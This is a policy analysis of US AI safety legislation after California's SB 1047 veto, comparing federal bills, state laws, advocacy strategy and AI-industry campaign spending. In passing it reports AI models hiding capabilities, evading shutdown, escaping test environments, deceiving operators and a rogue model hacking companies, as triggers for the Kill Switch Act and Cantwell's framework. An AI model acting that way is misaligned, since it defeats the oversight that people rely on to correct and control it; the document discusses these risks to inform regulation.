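Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His three main objections were to the bill itself.

The first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. This gap was real, because the state agency could have lowered the computation threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million cost threshold. A cheap model that could help design a biological weapon would have stayed outside the law. But the gap was a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. A law could also close the gap by defining covered models by what they can do. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill text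 on Senator Mark Warner's website covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety.

Newsom also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards whether a system handled sensitive data and critical decisions or only basic tasks. That is a sensible objection to many kinds of AI regulation, since a hospital that uses a model for diagnosis probably needs stricter rules than a shop that uses it to write advertisements. The objection is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because a person who wants help with a weapon can use the same general-purpose model as the shop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that the state would have no way to enforce limits on use once a company had developed a dangerous system unsafely.

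Newsom's remaining objection was that regulation should follow evidence and keep up with the technology. He cited the institute's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence he wanted. The bill allowed for change, since developers had to review their protocols every year and the state had to update its thresholds. But his objection was strongest on evidence, because in 2024 nobody had much about how well the required precautions would work. He asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to analyse the risks of leading models. California later adopted a narrower law.

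### Federal bills with binding duties

Members of Congress have since proposed mandates that would give the government much more direct power than SB 1047 would have given California. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What developers would have to do | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Test their own models, follow a safety protocol, hire auditors and report incidents | Private auditors and the state attorney general |
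| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) | Meet security and red-teaming standards, and keep risky models off the market | A new office in the Department of Commerce |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Take part in federal testing | A new programme in the Department of Energy |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Be able to shut models down, report incidents and obey shutdown orders | The Department of Homeland Security |
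| American AI Security Act (2026) | Submit models before release and generally follow the reviewers' recommendations | The National Security Agency |

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a model bill, a draft for legislators to adopt, that would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most powerful AI systems. That December, senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited companies from deploying risky ones, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). The bill expired a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

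Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. Blumenthal wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

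The Hawley-Blumenthal bill addresses the risk that a developer will decline to be tested. It does less to stop companies from ignoring the findings. As introduced, it would make developers take the tests without requiring them to pass, so a company could cooperate fully, receive a worrying result and still release its model. The Department of Energy would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

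The *AI Kill Switch Act* focuses on systems that are already causing trouble. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

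An order could follow if a model hid its capabilities, evaded a shutdown or escaped human control, or if its conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. The fines could reach $20 million a day, according to Politico, though the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* describes them as $20 million per violation. If Politico is right, defying an order for one day could cost twice as much as a first violation of SB 1047 for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

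But the bill would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, and generally only to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. A well-funded company that had trained a very capable model but had not yet sold much would be exempt. This exemption is strange in a bill about AI systems that escape control, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions each year through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Officials might therefore be able to close part of this gap.

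The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, two groups that favour safeguards on powerful AI, have endorsed the bill. In August Lieu said Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year because AI agents were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

Gottheimer and Lawler's *American AI Security Act* comes closest to a compulsory version of the institute's work. Developers would have to show the NSA their model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, and do so again after substantial modifications. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk.

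This bill covers both developers that refuse testing and those that ignore the findings, since a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. Its weak point is the deadline. If a company submitted a model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to finish its review, or until 30 April with an extension. If the NSA missed that date, the company could release the model without a completed review. This rule stops officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, but a company could also benefit from a slow review. Much would therefore depend on when the review period starts and whether incomplete paperwork stops it.

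The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee less than two months before the end of the session. These bills, like the codification bill, will expire if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027. Lieu and Gottheimer will then be in the majority. Moran will be in the minority, but he helps lead the new AI safety caucus, which plans to help write and advance bills.

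### Who would carry out the reviews

A mandate is of little use if nobody can tell whether companies are complying. Supporters of codification see this as a reason to build up the institute first, but most of these bills assign someone else to check compliance.

The 2024 Senate bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Center for AI Policy's draft would each create their own reviewer. Advocates for these bills don't need the institute written into law first, because one law would create both the requirements and the office that enforces them. The new office would still have to find money and staff, and would compete with AI companies for the same people. Its one advantage over the institute would be a legal right to see the models.

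Gottheimer's bill relies on an existing agency, the NSA, which has security clearances, classified facilities and long experience with cyberattacks. That experience is less obviously relevant to biological weapons, and the NSA would need people who know how to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. The institute has practised this since 2024 and could lend its staff or methods, with or without a statute.

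The Kill Switch Act also uses an existing department, Homeland Security, but its need for testers is easier to overlook. The department can count deaths and estimate damage after an attack. It would find it much harder to show that a model was hiding its capabilities, which is one of the events that could justify an order. For that, it would need its own experts or have to rely on the company's incident reports and the institute.

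SB 1047 would have left most of the work to companies, which would have run the tests and paid private auditors to check their compliance, while the attorney general handled violations. This approach needs fewer government experts but does need competent auditors. The bill required annual audits from the start of 2026 but gave the state until 2027 to write binding rules for them, so the first auditors might have had to work out for themselves what a good audit involved.

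Liability law depends even less on a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposes that when some advanced systems cause harm, courts should presume the developer was negligent unless it can prove otherwise. A company would have a financial reason to test carefully even if no official saw its model. The rule would do less to prevent a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

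Advocates can therefore ask for some mandates before a strong institute exists. Requirements for incident reports, published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and a working shutdown mechanism are mostly ones that companies can meet themselves, and a fairly small office could enforce them. But compulsory government review before release needs enough skilled reviewers from the start, especially with a deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill.

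## The case for pursuing both at once

Some advocates think they can pursue both. A law for the institute and a law that binds developers can come from different legislatures, with different sponsors and supporters, so advocates can divide the two aims between Congress and the states. They can also ask Congress for a single law that does both.

### Two ways to combine the aims

Congress could make the institute permanent while the states impose binding requirements on developers. The institute would work out how to test models, using access that companies give voluntarily, and state law would make developers take its findings seriously.

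An early version of SB 1047 shows how this could work. A developer could avoid some duties by determining that its model was safe. But the determination would not count if the developer had overlooked a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that the institute had already identified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. For example, if the institute had reported that a common test failed to detect hacking ability, a developer that relied on that test anyway would still have had those duties. A federal office with no power over companies would thus have affected what California law required of them.

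This only works if the institute can share what it learns with states, and officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its reviews. The House codification bill would also bar states from regulating companies on the basis of information the companies provided voluntarily. Advocates who want the two levels of government to help each other therefore have to care what the federal bill says, not only whether it passes.

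Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which helped lead the campaign to write the testing institute into law, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that states should retain full authority to legislate until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework.

A joint bill would make the institute permanent and give it binding requirements to administer. ControlAI proposes something close to this. It wants Congress to give permanent authority to a renamed US AI Security Institute, which would become an independent security and regulatory agency.

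In 2024 *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* raised a similar idea by challenging OpenAI to say whether it would support SB 1047 as a federal law, with the institute, NIST and the Department of Justice in charge. The question was meant to show whether OpenAI objected to state legislation or to the duties themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* has since proposed a stronger institute and a national framework built on what state safety laws already have in common, so the company now accepts some joint approach, at least in outline. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also put the institute and the rules for frontier developers under one title, although it would also limit state law.

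A joint bill is attractive because it would establish the testers and their legal right to test at the same time. But companies may be less open with an office that can punish them, and their lawyers would probably want to see everything before the office does.

### Who supported what in 2024

Records from 2024 suggest that several of the most active advocacy groups pursued both aims, which would be surprising if the two were incompatible. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists the signatories of the July letter for the institute, SIIA published those of the October letter, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed SB 1047's supporters in the spring.

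| Group | Letters for the institute | SB 1047 | Backed in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | July and October | Sponsor | Both |
| Encode | July and October | Sponsor | Both |
| FAR AI | July and October | Supporter | Both |
| Future of Life Institute | July | Supporter | Both |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | July and October | Not established | The institute |
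| Center for AI Policy | July and October | Not established | The institute |
| Redwood Research | Neither | Supporter | SB 1047 |
| The Future Society | Neither | Supporter | SB 1047 |
| ControlAI | Neither | Not established | Neither |

The gaps in the table are weak evidence of any group's views. The committee drew up its list before the bill reached the Assembly, so the list would miss groups that joined later. The Center for AI Policy published its own draft law for federal permits that year, so it favoured mandates whatever it thought of SB 1047. Redwood Research is a technical research organisation and may not sign many letters to Congress. ControlAI's London origins could explain its absence from both campaigns.

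The groups that backed both were serious about each. While the Future of Life Institute was supporting a voluntary federal office, it also asked California to make SB 1047 stricter. It said companies "should not be grading their own homework", so it wanted either the state or certified outside auditors to check compliance.

Companies and trade associations often took different positions on the letters and on SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta signed both letters and Google signed the second, but all three opposed SB 1047, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. SIIA and TechNet, another trade association, also signed the October letter and opposed the bill. Anthropic signed in October too, and had cautiously supported the amended bill. Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill but appears on neither letter.

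Advocates could pursue both aims, but most of their industry allies would join them for only one. Still, the two campaigns did coexist. OpenAI and Meta signed the July letter alongside two of SB 1047's sponsors while the bill was still moving through the California legislature. They signed with the same groups again in October, but that is weaker evidence because Newsom had by then vetoed the bill, as the companies wanted.

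A third letter suggests that this cooperation depended on careful wording. On 21 November 2024, eleven groups, including Encode, ARI, the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, urged Congress to finish several AI bills, among them both codification bills. The letter, which SIIA (2024) signed and published, warned of bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents", meaning systems that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. The October letter, which had 66 signatures, mentioned no such dangers. No large AI company signed the November letter. Its blunter language may have deterred companies, but it also covered more bills, and its organisers may not have asked the same people.

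Advocates have continued to pursue both aims since then. *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) collects endorsements of the voluntary Senate bill that Young and Cantwell reintroduced in February 2026, including one from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In August, ARI (2026) published a blueprint for the federal government to hold developers' safety frameworks to minimum standards, with independent checks on compliance. The Alliance for Secure AI also endorsed the voluntary bill but asked Congress to follow it with legislation on AI's effects on workers and families. Months later, the group endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act.

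### The radical flank effect

One argument for running both campaigns is that each might change how people see the other. Researchers who study social movements call the effect that a movement's radicals have on its moderates the **radical flank effect**. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the radicals discredit everyone associated with them.

A senator who has just heard ControlAI ask for limits on superintelligence might find a small voluntary testing office easy to accept. But the senator could also decide that anyone worried about AI catastrophe wants to shut the industry down, and become suspicious of the testing office too.

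Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. One experiment was about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the moderate group the same but varied whether the second group had a radical agenda and whether it used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence.

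Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, but a radical agenda did not have this effect. The radical tactics made the moderates seem less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more and therefore supported them more.

Groups that want mandates and groups that want a voluntary institute mostly use the same tactics, such as writing letters, meeting legislators and testifying at hearings. They differ in what they ask for, and that difference had little effect in the experiments. The results therefore give advocates little reason to expect that demanding mandates will make the institute more popular.

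The result may also not apply to legislators. The participants were members of the public giving their opinions online, and they did not have to worry about donors, party leaders or a large employer in their district. A few Republican senators helped to keep codification out of the 2024 defence bill, and a modest rise in public sympathy might not have moved them. The effect also depended on the contrast between a moderate group and a separate radical one, which a legislator who hears both requests from Encode would not see.

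Even if the effect did carry over to lobbying, it would help the moderate demand, which here is the voluntary institute. Advocates who mainly want binding requirements would benefit only if greater support for the institute made those requirements easier to pass later.

People involved in the SB 1047 fight made both kinds of prediction. Astral Codex Ten reports that after the veto some supporters warned technology companies that they had rejected the best deal they would ever get, and that people much more hostile to the industry would write the next bill. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, replied that an alliance with unions and other critics of AI could turn the safety movement into the "anti-AI" movement its opponents had accused it of being. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces on issues such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

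California's next step was closer to Ball's suggestion than to the warning. In 2025 it adopted SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both bills, and Anthropic supported SB 53. The maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate, but a bill with smaller fines is easier to pass anyway, and one case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

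### Senator Cantwell's path from one aim to the other

The same legislator can pursue both aims, as Senator Cantwell has. In 2024 she was the lead sponsor of the Senate bill to codify a voluntary institute. In February 2026 she cosponsored the new version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), and she still described its standards as voluntary in a statement from the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026). A month later she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). On 7 October she released a framework for frontier AI that goes much further.

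Nothing in the framework binds anyone yet. It has no legislative text, and a Democratic committee aide said it could become more than one bill, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If Congress enacted it as described, developers of covered models would have to:

- meet safety standards written by NIST, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls "enforceable"
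- give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents
- disclose significant risks and what they are doing about them
- report safety incidents, including cases where an AI system unsafely improves itself or other models without human instruction.

The framework is less clear about whether a failed audit would stop a release. Its introduction says that covered models "should not be released" until an independent audit confirms that they meet the standards. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* points out that the later section on audits doesn't repeat this condition. This is probably the most important thing for a future bill to settle, since without the condition developers would have to undergo audits but not pass them, as with the tests in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

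Penalties are also undecided. The aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the details would emerge as Cantwell's staff turned the framework into a bill and brought in partners.

Continuous testing would give federal experts a much larger role than they had in her earlier bills. The aide thought government specialists might be suited to tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might have more expertise in testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments.

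Cantwell's example is good evidence that sponsoring a voluntary institute doesn't permanently commit a legislator to voluntary measures, but weaker evidence that codification leads to mandates. The Hugging Face hack became public between February and October, and her framework specifically mentions agents that escape secure testing environments. She might have reached the same position without ever sponsoring a codification bill.

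### Accepting the voluntary half

The main objection to pursuing both is that legislators can grant only the easier request. Companies can make this more likely by supporting the institute and opposing binding requirements, as OpenAI, Meta and Google did in 2024.

Opponents of SB 1047 used the institute this way in August 2024. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups urged Assembly members to vote against the bill, arguing that "the federal government IS acting" and pointing to new draft guidance from the institute. A month earlier, two of the bill's sponsors had asked Congress to make the institute permanent.

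A committee could split Cantwell's framework in a similar way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked her reliance on NIST because companies can usually choose whether to follow NIST's standards, but it objected to making audits a condition of release. A committee that took this advice could keep the standards, remove the duty to follow them and end up with something close to the voluntary bill Cantwell had already cosponsored.

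Supporters of a joint approach can reasonably reply that business groups would have had most of their argument against SB 1047 even if no safety group had asked Congress for anything. The institute had issued its guidance under Biden's executive order, without any statute, and the business groups also cited voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House. Opponents in Washington also did not accept the voluntary half of the approach in 2024, since both bills to write the institute into law failed.

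Advocates could also try to make a joint bill harder to split by announcing in advance that they would oppose it if Congress removed the binding duties. But legislators would have to believe them, and what happened in 2024 gives some reason for doubt. The Future of Life Institute objected strongly to the House bill's rule against using companies' information to regulate them, then signed the November letter urging Congress to finish work on that bill and its Senate counterpart. Congress could still have removed the rule, but a legislator might fairly have guessed that the group would accept the bill either way.

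This problem is smaller if advocates seek the institute in Congress and binding requirements in the states. A US senator who agrees to write the institute into law has no vote on a California bill, so the two requests can't be traded against each other unless Congress limits state law in the same package.

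## Whether one campaign uses up what the other needs

Even when legislators can't trade one request against the other, the two campaigns may compete for the same resources. People in politics call these resources political capital, a term that covers several things: money, staff, credibility with legislators, legislators' time, and the opposition a campaign provokes. A campaign can use up some of these while adding to others. A lobbyist can't spend the same hour on two bills, but a public fight over a bill can bring in donors who would otherwise have given nothing.

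### Money

Advocates had little money to divide in 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post-mortem of the Center for AI Policy by a former employee, estimates that direct advocacy received around $20 million a year, out of perhaps $800 million spent on AI safety. This was a rough guess based on public grant records and a conversation with someone who knew the field. The author thought advocacy's true share could be from 1 to 15 percent.

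Tax law helps keep the sum small. Donors to a 501(c)(4), the kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely, can't deduct their gifts, and foundations often can't fund such groups. A foundation can therefore pay for a study of AI testing much more easily than for lobbying Congress about it.

Total funding for AI safety advocacy has grown, so money for one aim doesn't have to come at the expense of the other. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety. That is as much as the former employee thought the whole field received in a year. Anthropic made the donation during a fight over binding rules, and a campaign that asked only for a voluntary institute might never have attracted it.

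Some of this new money could help both aims. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, which leaves lobbying and public education. Money for election advertising is less flexible because it can help elect a sympathetic senator but can't pay anyone to go through a codification bill with that senator's staff.

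### Staff

Staff time is harder to expand than money. The Center for AI Policy had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress, so any time they spent on a bill to codify the institute left less for the center's own draft law for federal permits.

The centre dealt with this by specialising in mandatory safety rules, which few other organisations would openly ask Congress for. It endorsed about a dozen milder bills but left most of the work on them to groups such as ARI. Endorsing a bill takes far less time than drafting one and finding sponsors, so a group can support a second aim with fairly little work if someone else leads that campaign.

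But there may not be enough people to lead both campaigns. Jason Green-Lowe, the centre's executive director, estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic. They counted more than ten fellowships that trained researchers but none that led directly into advocacy. Both had reasons to stress the shortage, since Green-Lowe was looking for donors and the former employee was arguing for more advocacy. The ratio also depends on whether someone who writes policy papers for congressional staff counts as a researcher or an advocate.

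If the estimate is roughly right, advocates are shorter of staff than of money. Most advocates in the field have at least ten years' experience, according to the post-mortem, and a large donation can't produce more of them within a few months. But some of their work serves both aims. A congressional aide who has learned why companies should test a model for hacking ability can use that knowledge on either kind of bill.

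### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy's closure in 2025 may not show that asking for mandates uses up a group's support. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings on Capitol Hill, and it brought student groups to Congress to demonstrate the dangers of AI. By its own account, three congressional offices accepted edits that made their bills stronger. It did not name the offices, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

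Its funding fell by more than half in 2025. By May it had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Several large funders had declined to support it, and Green-Lowe said none had given him a specific criticism of its work. Some told him they had better opportunities, or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer.

In online discussions of his appeal for donations, some people praised the team and offered money, but one pointed out that the centre itself admitted its reputation had become much worse since 2024. Another warned that the large funders probably had private information and good reasons for keeping their criticism private, so small donors should be wary of giving money when those funders had refused.

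*And the need for more AIS advocacy work* confirms that the centre had internal problems. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. The former employee at first mainly blamed funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy, but gave more weight to the centre's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders.

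Groups with milder demands did better. ARI, which had made the voluntary institute one of its main causes, built Washington's largest AI policy team with help from a large grant recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). But Encode received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute after co-sponsoring SB 1047. Funders were evidently willing to support some groups that wanted binding rules, so the centre's demands can't fully explain its closure.

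### Credibility and legislators' time

The centre lost credibility with funders, but there is less evidence that it did with legislators. The House Science Committee linked to the centre's endorsements of several bills, and in 2024 the centre backed the committee's codification bill while promoting its own draft law. Legislators who wanted to create a voluntary institute apparently still found the centre useful, even though it wanted far more than that.

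Some demands seem to damage an advocate's credibility more than others. The centre's staff found that proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research met with blank stares and ended meetings quickly, while proposals for mandatory audits led to further invitations. But ideas about what is reasonable can change fast. An advocate who proposed a pause in the autumn of 2026 could at least point to the Sanders-Casar bill.

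Legislators' time is scarce. Green-Lowe guessed that an average congressional aide might have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Some funders therefore worried that each new advocacy group would take meetings away from a better group.

The former employee thinks this worry is exaggerated, because a good meeting can make an office more interested in the whole subject. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, came to the centre's student demonstrations and later attended other AI safety events. He was already interested, so his case is weak evidence, but the general point is plausible. Green-Lowe's estimate is also for an average aide. The aides responsible for AI clearly found more time, since the centre met them in most offices for half an hour about once a quarter.

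Party leaders in the House and Senate can schedule only so many votes, however interested members become, and a week of floor debate on compulsory testing can't be used for anything else. This limit matters most at the end of a session, as the sponsors of the codification bills found in 2024. State legislatures have their own calendars, so a campaign for a California law takes no floor time from a bill in Congress.

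### Leicht's predictions about the veto

SB 1047 may have harmed political capital most by increasing opposition. Soon after Newsom's veto, Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that it could damage safety policy far beyond California. He was writing mainly about governments abroad, but most of his reasoning applies to American states and Congress too.

Leicht expected the veto of SB 1047 to give politicians who preferred to leave the industry alone an excuse to do so. If a safety bill was too risky for California, which is rich and known for regulating business, politicians in poorer places could say it was too risky for them too. He thought supporters had made this worse by calling the bill minimal, since people elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety rules was too weak to pass even a minimal bill.

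Newsom's veto of SB 1047 didn't stop large American states from regulating the same companies. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Leicht may still have been right about some foreign governments.

He also thought other governments would doubt that California would help enforce their rules, although most leading developers are based there. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, should ease this doubt a little, because it lets the state's attorney general sue developers. But it doesn't commit California to enforcing anyone else's rules.

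Leicht's prediction about computation thresholds has held up worst. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for picking out models by their size and cost, and Leicht expected opponents to repeat the criticism whenever another bill used such a threshold. Legislators have kept using these thresholds anyway. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply above 10^26 operations, as would two later bills, Utah's HB 286 and the federal FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). SB 1047 combined its threshold with a model's training cost, whereas SB 53 and the Utah bill put the heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue.

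Leicht's most convincing prediction was that future bills would meet organised opponents from the start. He thought the fight over SB 1047, which advocates lost, was the easiest they would ever have. Before it, advocates could present safety rules as common sense that hardly anyone opposed. The fight brought together companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics, who would already know each other and would recognise the next bill.

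Events in Utah partly support him. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those running popular chatbots would also have had to publish a plan to protect children. The bill would have given whistleblowers the right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

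The Utah bill had far lighter duties than SB 1047, and its author, Fiefia, belonged to the president's party, but neither fact protected it. Weakening a mandate may therefore not spare advocates a fight. The fight didn't end Fiefia's career, though. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### What survived from SB 1047

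New laws don't show that the SB 1047 campaign worked if they leave out most of what its supporters wanted. The table compares SB 1047 with the laws of the two states that acted in 2025.

| Duty in SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a safety protocol and publish a version of it | Survived | Survived |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Weakened: usually 15 days | Survived |
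| Protect whistleblowers | Weakened: mainly covers employees who work on safety risks | Vanished |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vanished | Vanished |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | Vanished | Vanished |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Vanished | Vanished |
| Identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Vanished | Vanished |
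| Pay fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, and 30 percent for later violations | Weakened: up to $1 million | Weakened: up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws kept requirements to disclose information to the public or the state, but dropped those that could have kept a dangerous model off the market or let an outsider check a company's claims. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks and then broadly do what it said. If the developer's plan is poor but truthful, the state has little power to demand a better one.

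These are still legal duties on frontier developers, and no American state had any in September 2024. Incident reports and published plans also give legislators evidence for stronger rules, and Newsom had said he wanted such evidence. Whether advocates should call this a success depends on what they would have had otherwise. New York provides only limited evidence about that, because Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, so the two laws aren't independent examples of what a legislature will accept.

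### The campaign money

The industry's opposition became much better funded after the veto. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. It wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. In filings with the Federal Election Commission, it had reported receiving $50.1 million in contributions by the end of 2025.

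Half of that came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker page based on federal filings. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million more in February 2026.

Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, is ARI's president and one of the main supporters of the voluntary institute. Public First runs the largest election campaign for stronger regulation, so his support for both suggests that he didn't think one would ruin the other.

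The totals and results in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published just after the election. At that point, two of the races Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
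| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings give lower figures because only some kinds of spending, mainly advertising for or against particular candidates, count as "independent expenditures". By late November, Citation Needed had found $37.3 million in independent expenditures by Leading the Future's committees. Its page on Public First lists $23.3 million, which may leave out late spending. The filings also may not fully show where the money went. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's committees had used shell companies to hide payments (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

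Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because the group mostly backed candidates in safe seats. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In its largest general-election campaign, Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina.

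The primary in New York's 12th congressional district is more revealing. According to Citation Needed, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. That was nearly all of its spending against federal candidates. An ambitious legislator could easily conclude that writing a mandate is dangerous. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's donors had therefore removed an expert opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

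Leading the Future also lost some of its own support over the attack. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again. The group also spent more than $2 million in Florida on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governor's race, and he then backed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. NDTV Profit reports all three setbacks.

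Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' summary of TechCrunch reporting, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, also won with Public First's help. According to Crowell & Moring, Wiener wants federal safety standards with independent verification, fines and whistleblower protections. The independent verification would bring back outside checks that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

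Wiener represents San Francisco, so his win is weak evidence of how voters elsewhere would treat a legislator who wrote a mandate. But worry about AI was widespread by then, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought it would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear these voters more than the industry's money.

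The industry can still gain a lot from its spending even if it wins few arguments, because it only has to stop a mandate once. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates of the Senate's 60-vote threshold.

There is little sign that this opposition has spread to the institute. The largest industry network reserved its attacks for a candidate who had written binding rules, and OpenAI, whose president helped to fund the network, has proposed a stronger institute. Opponents have so far mostly targeted mandates, which makes mandates harder to pass but leaves the codification campaign with relatively little opposition.

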